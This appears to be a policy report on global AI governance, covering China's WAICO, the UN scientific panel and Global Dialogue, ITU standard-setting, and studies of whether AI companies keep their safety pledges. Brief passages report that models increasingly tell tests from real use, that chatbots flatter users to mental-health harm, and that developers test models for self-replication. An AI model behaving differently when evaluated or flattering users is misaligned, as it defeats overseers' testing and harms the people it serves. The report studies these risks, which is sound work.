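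Technology deals can spread standards without a vote. A ministry that trained its staff on Chinese testing tools and built its services on an open Chinese model would have a practical reason to prefer standards that suited them, and changing supplier later would be expensive. SESEC regards it as an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. Most members have limited technical abilities, which makes such dependence more likely.

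Members could reduce the risk by using the organisation to compare several suppliers. Kazakhstan is already keeping its options open, as it also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. A poorer country that receives a free Chinese system and no competing offer would have less choice, despite the principle of digital sovereignty.

WAICO might also become a caucus, a group whose members agree on positions before they go to the UN. Magliveras cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. The founding agreement provides for global governance in line with the UN process, and SESEC lists support for the UN as WAICO's third priority. If all 38 founding states voted together in the General Assembly, they would have about a fifth of the votes. They would need many other countries to win a vote, but they could arrive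 with a common text while others were still consulting.

However, unity would be hard to maintain because Brazil and Kenya have interests and partners that Belarus and Cuba do not share. Magliveras also mentions the idea that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Brazil. Their memberships overlap, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are in BRICS and were not among the 37 signatories, so the two groups could easily take different positions.

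Based on evidence up to early December 2026, the organization will most likely begin with training and technology deals. Such deals fit what Chinese officials say they want, offer members something useful, and do not require 38 governments to agree on how to regulate AI. The Council's first budget and projects will be a better guide to the organization's direction than the founding principles, particularly if they show who supplies the technology and whether members can choose a supplier from outside China.

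## The United Nations and its standards body, where the two models meet

China's government presents WAICO as supporting the UN, where it wants states to settle the main questions about AI. But the UN's own arrangements also include people from outside government. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's members are experts who serve in a personal capacity. Companies and civil society groups speak alongside ministers in the dialogue, but only governments negotiate.

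### What resolution 79/325 set up

A UN advisory group had recommended both bodies, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers only civilian uses of AI.

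Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states and other participants have these roles:

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, for three years | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Who selects | The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session |
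| Who writes | The panel, which may not prescribe policies | The co-chairs, who choose the main topics and draft a summary |
| Who negotiates | Nobody outside the panel | Governments, in consultations that the 2027 co-chairs will lead |
| Who may take the floor | The panel's co-chairs present its findings | States and stakeholders, with a separate segment for governments |

States can nominate candidates for the panel, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Once the Assembly has appointed the members, governments have no right to approve the panel's text, although they do have that right over the summaries of the UN's climate panel.

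Governments have more control over the Dialogue. In 2027 its co-chairs will hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. The co-chairs have to take account of contributions from other stakeholders, but those stakeholders will have no part in the agreement. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. By Raymond and DeNardis's test, the Dialogue falls short of multistakeholder governance because companies and civil society can contribute to it but have no authority.

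According to the UN meeting record, when the Assembly adopted this compromise, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder format, while the G77 and China stressed sovereignty, capacity-building and a full role for developing countries.

### American rejection and Chinese support

The United States had not forced a vote on the resolution. But four weeks later, on 24 September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government opposed all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

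The General Assembly launched the Dialogue the next day. The US government had rejected the process and stayed away, but the open format allowed the American companies Microsoft and Meta to take part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing gaps in AI infrastructure, while Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American government's AI plan.

CSIS attributes the rejection to worries about burdensome regulation, values the administration does not share and Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration would rather have other countries adopt American technology and the standards that come with it. None of this is a defence of the multistakeholder model. In a separate statement at the UN, US officials insisted that AI governance must "respect national sovereignty", a phrase more often heard from Chinese diplomats. Washington takes sovereignty to mean that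 the UN should stay out of AI governance, while Beijing takes it to mean that every state should have an equal say at the UN.

At the launch, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and said that governance must not become the preserve of wealthy nations (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He hoped that WAICO and the Dialogue would reinforce each other. He spoke throughout about the rights of countries and did not mention companies or civil society, although the meeting was open to both.

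The American position has since softened only slightly. Kratsios repeated it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official still opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

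### The scientific panel and its critics

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places on the panel. The Assembly would normally have approved the Secretary-General's list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did China and Russia. Two of the 40 experts are from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

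Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that an American diplomat said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". This is a weak objection to the panel, which can only assess evidence. It is a stronger objection to the Dialogue, where governments could turn "common understandings" into the first draft of later rules, though even these would not bind a state that disagreed.

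Other governments supported the panel but had doubts about its independence. In the UN record of the debate, Ukraine objected that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China's representative was more interested in the subject matter and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

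The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so once appointed. It requires donations to the panel and the Dialogue to be public, but does not require the UN to publish the conflict-of-interest disclosures. Readers may therefore have no official way to check whether a member's employer has a stake in a finding.

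The members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks and released it at the start of July. The briefing by Tanner and colleagues lists some of the main findings. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling these agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

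The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Ressa said all 40 members agreed on the findings, which she called "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This agreement makes the report hard to dismiss as one faction's view, but the report may leave out warnings that most members would have accepted. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Bengio was less restrained in person, telling delegates in Geneva that AI development was on a "seriously dangerous" path and that member states needed to "wake up".

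Two days after this presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in an article that Tanner and colleagues cite that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Some of the panel's members come from industry, as Ressa acknowledged on stage. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of people who know how companies build these systems, so the UN would probably do better to publish the disclosures and the working rules that Britain asked for.

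### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026 was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations. The delegations included more than 60 ministers, and over 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave states more time on the first day, with two hours for the governments' plenary and one hour for the multistakeholder plenary that followed. In the governments' session, most speakers had three minutes before the organisers switched off their microphones, so they had little chance to respond to one another. Stakeholders had a better position in the thematic discussions, where they could sign up to speak alongside states and, according to the UN's call for volunteers, apply to co-chair.

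In the consultation before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. IT-Online reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, and that more than 500 of the 1,500-plus submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

These results depend partly on how the organisers asked the question. Their form, which the OECD (2026) also filled in, offered seven themes from the resolution and let respondents select up to four, without asking them to rank their choices. "First" therefore probably means the theme each group selected most often, and many governments may have selected safety as well. The announcement gave no percentages, so the groups could have differed widely or hardly at all.

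Where the respondents came from may also explain some of the difference. A ministry without computing power or trained staff has an obvious reason to ask for both. If many of the governments that replied were from poorer countries, and many of the companies and campaigners were from richer ones, the split would partly reflect what each country lacks.

Individual submissions also show that groups outside government wanted different things. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition, listed safety first among its reasons and cited rapidly growing evidence of harm from AI. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments", which the General Assembly had not offered.

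The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later recorded four areas where they saw views converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
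- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity appears in two of the four areas. Safety has no area of its own, although it was one of the meeting's four themes and the most common first priority outside government. The list is closer to what governments had asked for. That could be because two diplomats wrote it, but they were also recording points of agreement, and participants may have agreed more about capacity than about safety.

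The consultation is therefore reasonable evidence that adding stakeholders changes which concerns reach the organisers, but it does not show that those concerns changed what governments would accept, because governments had not yet negotiated anything. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test because outsiders will be able to compare their submissions with whatever governments agree. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will lead it, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

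Civil society groups were fairly positive about the first session. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs' efforts to bring in different groups and recommended ways to make the second meeting more inclusive.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

The United States attended this time, though without a minister. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, talked about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, who again supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance. He offered help to developing countries and presented Chinese open models as a cheaper way for them to use AI.

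In the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Commission's Roberto Viola said governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The EU wanted the panel to work "free of any external pressure or influence" and called for multistakeholder participation throughout international AI governance. The EU thus accepts the UN as a venue, as China does, but wants independent experts to have a larger role there.

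Many developing countries supported parts of both positions. Zambia spoke for a group of states, co-founded by China, that promotes AI capacity-building. According to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, the group defended each country's right to choose its own path and wanted developers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. Although the group put capacity first, it also proposed sharing risk assessment tools and safety test data. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for auditable rules. In one of the plainest statements of the state-centric model made in Geneva, Cambodia's minister invited technology companies to join governments as a "junior partner".

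Governments could give these speeches without settling their differences. The think tank Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus can reduce an agreement to what every member will accept, and that the UN cannot overrule a government on technology. That week, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

### Chief executives beside heads of state

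The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch on 2 July 2026, gives companies a more prominent place. Its members include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and the chief executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Salesforce, Cohere and Qualcomm. The Chinese equipment maker ZTE is also a member, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is.

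The commission cannot make rules. Its task is to widen access to AI, build trust and help the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU modelled it on a broadband commission from 2010. About a quarter of the world's population remains unconnected after 15 years of the broadband commission's advocacy, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Civil society and academia have no seats. An open letter objected to states and companies shaping AI governance by themselves. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people AI has harmed. Civil society groups could attend the ITU's summit that week, but sitting in the audience is less useful than meeting regularly with presidents.

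A company that sells chips or cloud services has a commercial interest in expanding access to AI, and the commission gives it direct contact with governments that are potential customers. Those governments may need the investment, so the arrangement could still help people get online, but nobody on the commission has the specific job of representing users.

### How AI standards get through the ITU

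The ITU also writes technical standards, which it calls recommendations. According to *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025), it had published over 150 related to AI by August 2025. States are the ITU's full members. Companies and research institutes can pay to join as "sector members", normally with their government's approval. They can then propose work, draft texts and lead groups, but only states vote at the assemblies and conferences that set the ITU's programme and elect its leaders.

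Most ITU standards are approved without a formal vote. A study group, one of the ITU's permanent technical committees, works on a text until the participants broadly agree. For an ordinary technical standard, states and companies then have four weeks to comment, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantial objection. When a standard could affect policy or regulation, the ITU consults governments first. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider it for approval, and it then passes only if no state's delegation at the meeting opposes it. Companies can therefore write most of a standard, but governments have the final say if it is sensitive.

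Industry-led bodies give governments no such position. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, people take part as individuals, and the chairs of a working group judge whether there is "rough consensus". At the IEEE, an engineers' association, individuals or companies vote on a draft, depending on the project. Officials can take part in either body but have no veto. ISO and the IEC, two other large international standards bodies, fall in between. Each country has one vote through its national standards organisation, which is private in the United States and part of the government in China.

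The ITU's rules suit a country that has a telecommunications ministry but few AI engineers, because its vote counts as much as any other country's. They also suit China, which has a ministry and many AI engineers. Mok argues that China wants to move AI standards to the UN, where governments would lead and companies and civil society would have little say. This seems right about governments and civil society, but it understates the role of companies, which do much of the ITU's technical work.

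### China's part in the new work

In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models (large general-purpose models adaptable to many tasks). CAICT, the Chinese state institute that runs the AIIA's secretariat, is leading the effort to turn the standard into a working test system. At the July 2026 summit CAICT launched an initiative that asks organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks.

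Two focus groups also started at the summit. These temporary groups prepare ideas for later standards. One deals with embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Its leaders are Chinese, and it will meet next in Hangzhou. The other deals with how to verify the identity of AI agents. It has support from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

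Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and trustworthy. In China, CAICT's safety tests cover forbidden content as well as technical failures, so other countries have reason to look closely at what it puts into an international test. But leading a group does not guarantee control over the result. A focus group cannot adopt a standard, a study group can reject its ideas, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer requires them.

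Western companies have neglected some of this work. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of the Chinese, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". The American government has paid more attention to the ITU. In 2025, a year ahead of schedule, it endorsed the organization's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, for a second term, despite its hostility to global AI governance.

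### Whom the Chinese delegates act for

CAICT and China Mobile belong to the state. Huawei and ZTE are harder to classify, because they sell equipment worldwide and have their own reasons to want standards that suit it.

Some evidence suggests that such companies act with the state. In 2019 Huawei, supported by two state-owned operators and the industry ministry, proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU. Critics feared that it would give governments more control over what people do online, but Huawei denied this. The ITU's rules encourage such cooperation, because a company cannot vote and needs a friendly government if a dispute becomes political.

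Other evidence suggests that companies follow their own interests. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, says that standards bring a company credibility and access to markets, and this applies equally to Chinese and French firms. Huawei's partnership with Thales and two foreign governments on agent identity would make little sense if its only purpose were to advance Chinese policy. The US State Department also consults American companies before ITU meetings, so cooperation with officials is not unique to China.

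An older case from mobile phone standards supports both views. In 2016 the Chinese computer maker Lenovo first backed a technology that the American firm Qualcomm favoured for part of the 5G standard, and later backed Huawei's. This suggests it was free to make a commercial choice. But when the story spread in China in 2018, people online called the company unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend it in public. A Chinese delegate who remembers this may hesitate to oppose a national champion even without an order from the ministry.

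The New IP proposal failed after Western governments and internet engineers objected, so state support does not guarantee success at the ITU. Most Chinese AI proposals so far serve the companies and the government equally well, so their joint support does not show which is leading the other. It would be more informative to see how a company such as Huawei responded if the ministry backed an AI standard that made the company's products harder to sell.

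## Whether companies keep their pledges, and when governments make them compulsory

Company pledges on AI safety, like ITU standards, start out voluntary. Companies have made enough of these pledges since 2023 for researchers to begin checking whether they are kept. The EU, California and China have made some of the pledged measures compulsory, while the US federal government still relies mainly on companies' voluntary agreement.

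### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies keep their pledges, covering the eight that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. For the pledge to protect model weights, for example, they checked whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point if the material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the phrase required. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

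Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, without specifying how. Meta earned this point for partnering with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

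The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better. This is plausible, since officials had consulted technology executives on the terms, and it makes a high score weak evidence that a pledge changed a company's behaviour.

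Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, none got full marks, and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' scores average 17%.) Some of the zeros are a little unfair, because several signatories hardly develop models of their own, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. But for each of the three questions, at least one company had published a satisfactory answer, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

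The study's main limitation is that only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A score of zero therefore means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its pledge. The scores can also be too generous, because a company can describe a practice well without following it. They are a better measure of how much the public can find out than of how safely companies behave.

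Google and Microsoft would presumably score higher now. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### The Seoul frameworks

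The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. Zhang and colleagues describe the other eight as having failed to honour the commitment. Those eight were all three Chinese signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

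Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The Chinese companies' record is therefore poor but not much worse than that of other non-American signatories. Some of the eight signatories that had not published a framework might argue that they have no model at the frontier, but they had still promised a framework.

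California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. A company that publishes one now may be obeying the law, so counts of published frameworks from 2026 onwards will be weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is fairly good evidence that companies act on worrying test results, but it does not show that they did so because of the Seoul commitments. A company would also want to avoid the lawsuits and public anger that would follow an attack.

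Tests have become less reliable. The same report warns that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A company could follow its framework honestly and still release a model that crosses one of its thresholds.

Two leading developers have loosened their pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called Anthropic's change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks. The director worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

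Competition played a part in both changes, so the promise to hold back was under pressure within two years of the Seoul summit. Companies did better at keeping the promise to publish a framework, which is much easier to keep.

### What outsiders know about Chinese developers

No equivalent of the White House study exists for the AIIA commitments. The companies chose which examples to disclose, so nobody outside them and the alliance can calculate what share of the promises they have kept.

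Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. DeepSeek has not published the results, so a study based on public disclosure would not count these tests.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies heavily on public documents, so a Chinese developer that shows test results to the Cyberspace Administration but not to the public will do badly in it, even if the tests were thorough. In the December 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu) got grades in the D range, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Meta and xAI also got grades in the D range, so low grades were not limited to Chinese companies.

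Outsiders do not know what risk baselines the AIIA signatories set, whether a model has ever missed one, or whether a company delayed a release after red-teaming, because neither the companies nor the alliance has published this information. American companies also keep much of this private, but outsiders can at least compare their releases with the thresholds they have published.

### How the EU and American states made frameworks compulsory

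The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is formally voluntary. But the AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance another way.

The code's chapter on safety and security resembles the Seoul commitments. It covers the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a company writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company estimates when its models might reach that tier. The company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which corresponds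 to the Seoul promise to halt otherwise.

Unlike the Seoul text, the code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. IBM and Mistral, which had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, thus agreed to write one for a regulator that could fine them. (The EU's 16-month delay for "high-risk" systems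 concerns a separate part of the Act, which regulates uses of AI such as recruitment.)

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes once a model passes a threshold. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical, but generally gives companies 72 hours to report.

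The duty to follow the framework matters most, because a company that ignores its own published rules now breaks the law. But the company still chooses its thresholds, and SB 53 lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The Seoul text left companies much the same freedom. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after SB 53 took effect. Neither state requires a developer to halt if it cannot make a model safe enough.

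California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, a year before signing SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 is much closer to what the leading companies were already doing.

### Chinese rules and the pledges they resemble

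In China, the law often came before the domestic pledge. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on generative AI came sixteen months before the AIIA commitments. The national standard GB/T 45654 came after the pledge, in April 2025, but it developed from a technical document that a standards committee had published in February 2024. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but a company that has to pass a security assessment has an obvious reason to meet it.

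Labelling AI-generated content is a clearer case of a rule following a promise, although the promise was made in the White House pledges and the Hiroshima code. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list China's labelling measures, issued in March 2025, among its binding rules. In the White House study, companies that make audio or images averaged 84% on this pledge, one of their best results. A government takes less risk when it requires something companies have already shown they can do.

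Chinese officials have addressed catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding documents. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre first published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, which makes it closer to the Seoul commitments than the AIIA pledge is. The September 2025 update made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Separate guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and advise companies to prepare for them.

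The amended Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 is binding and includes new language on monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks. This language resembles the AIIA promise to manage risks throughout a model's development and use. But the new article on AI mainly sets tasks for the state and does not specify which tests a developer must run or when to stop.

| Rule | Earlier pledge it resembles | Penalty for a developer |
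| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice, backed by the AI Act | Seoul thresholds, frameworks and promise to halt | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Seoul frameworks | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Seoul frameworks | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI rules and GB/T 45654 | AIIA testing and transparency, though the rules came first | Under the rules, fines under existing laws or suspension of the service |
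| China's labelling measures | White House and Hiroshima promises on marking content | Penalties under existing laws |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Seoul risk assessments | None |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | AIIA risk management | Higher general fines for security failures, but none specific to the AI article |

A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing, so SB 53 probably influences companies more through publicity and the fear of lawsuits. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover would be large for any company. An order to suspend a service could cost a Chinese chatbot company more than either fine.

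Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make frontier safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. They have some reason to hope it will, because the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They also cite Chinese scholars who describe a shift from "soft law first" towards a mix of voluntary and binding rules.

In a recent case, the AIIA helped carry out a policy that officials had already chosen, rather than trying out a future rule. An open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security, and the alliance issued guidance on how to monitor it and shut it down.

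### Washington's voluntary system

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concentrates on hacking, whereas the Seoul commitments apply to severe risks of any kind (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also work with officials to select those partners.

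An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

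Getting companies to participate became a problem. Three weeks after the signing, the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for a voluntary review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Such public pressure can work on a well-known company but is less likely to work on one the public has never heard of.

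Officials met leading AI companies at the White House in early August and completed the detailed framework that month. They did not publish it, which made smaller developers unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

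The good reasons for keeping a test for hacking ability secret do not obviously extend to the rules on what companies and the government owe each other. Researchers cannot check whether a company has kept to terms they have never seen, whereas they could at least read the 2023 pledges before scoring them.

The administration has used compulsion as well as consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may see the "voluntary" review as the safer choice. Tanner and colleagues note another source of pressure, a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

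On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord. It has four layers, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
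- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord's third layer goes beyond the Seoul text, under which companies were only asked to explain what part, if any, outsiders played. But unlike the Seoul text, the accord as Mascellino describes it sets no threshold at which a company must halt. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

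The accord had no deadlines until the six companies agreed to some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee. These deadlines are easy to check, which is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

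Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, a requirement the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

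### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

The content of the new rules is good evidence that pledges prepare the way for law. Holden Karnofsky, who gave if-then commitments their name, argued that companies could use them to prototype regulation. Zhang and colleagues find that the companies' frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. Legislators would have found it harder to require a safety framework if no company had written one.

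Executive Order 14409 might serve a similar purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as voluntary in form but creating significant institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review period before release. A future Congress could make the review compulsory without designing the tests from scratch.

The main evidence for the claim that pledges delay law comes from Washington. The companies meant their 2023 promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, and more than three years later no federal law does. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, when the White House presented the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Wang and colleagues also warn that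 a public promise can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action.

However, it is hard to show that the pledges caused the delay. The Trump administration opposed what it saw as burdensome AI regulation well before it had an accord to offer instead, and members of Congress have kept proposing binding rules since. South Korea co-hosted the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments, but its AI Basic Act still took effect in January 2026. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

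Pledges do not reliably produce laws either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies had made any of these pledges, so the pledges influenced the later code but not the decision to legislate. In China, the main rules on generative AI preceded the AIIA commitments. The evidence better fits the view that pledges influence what a law contains once a government has decided to pass one.

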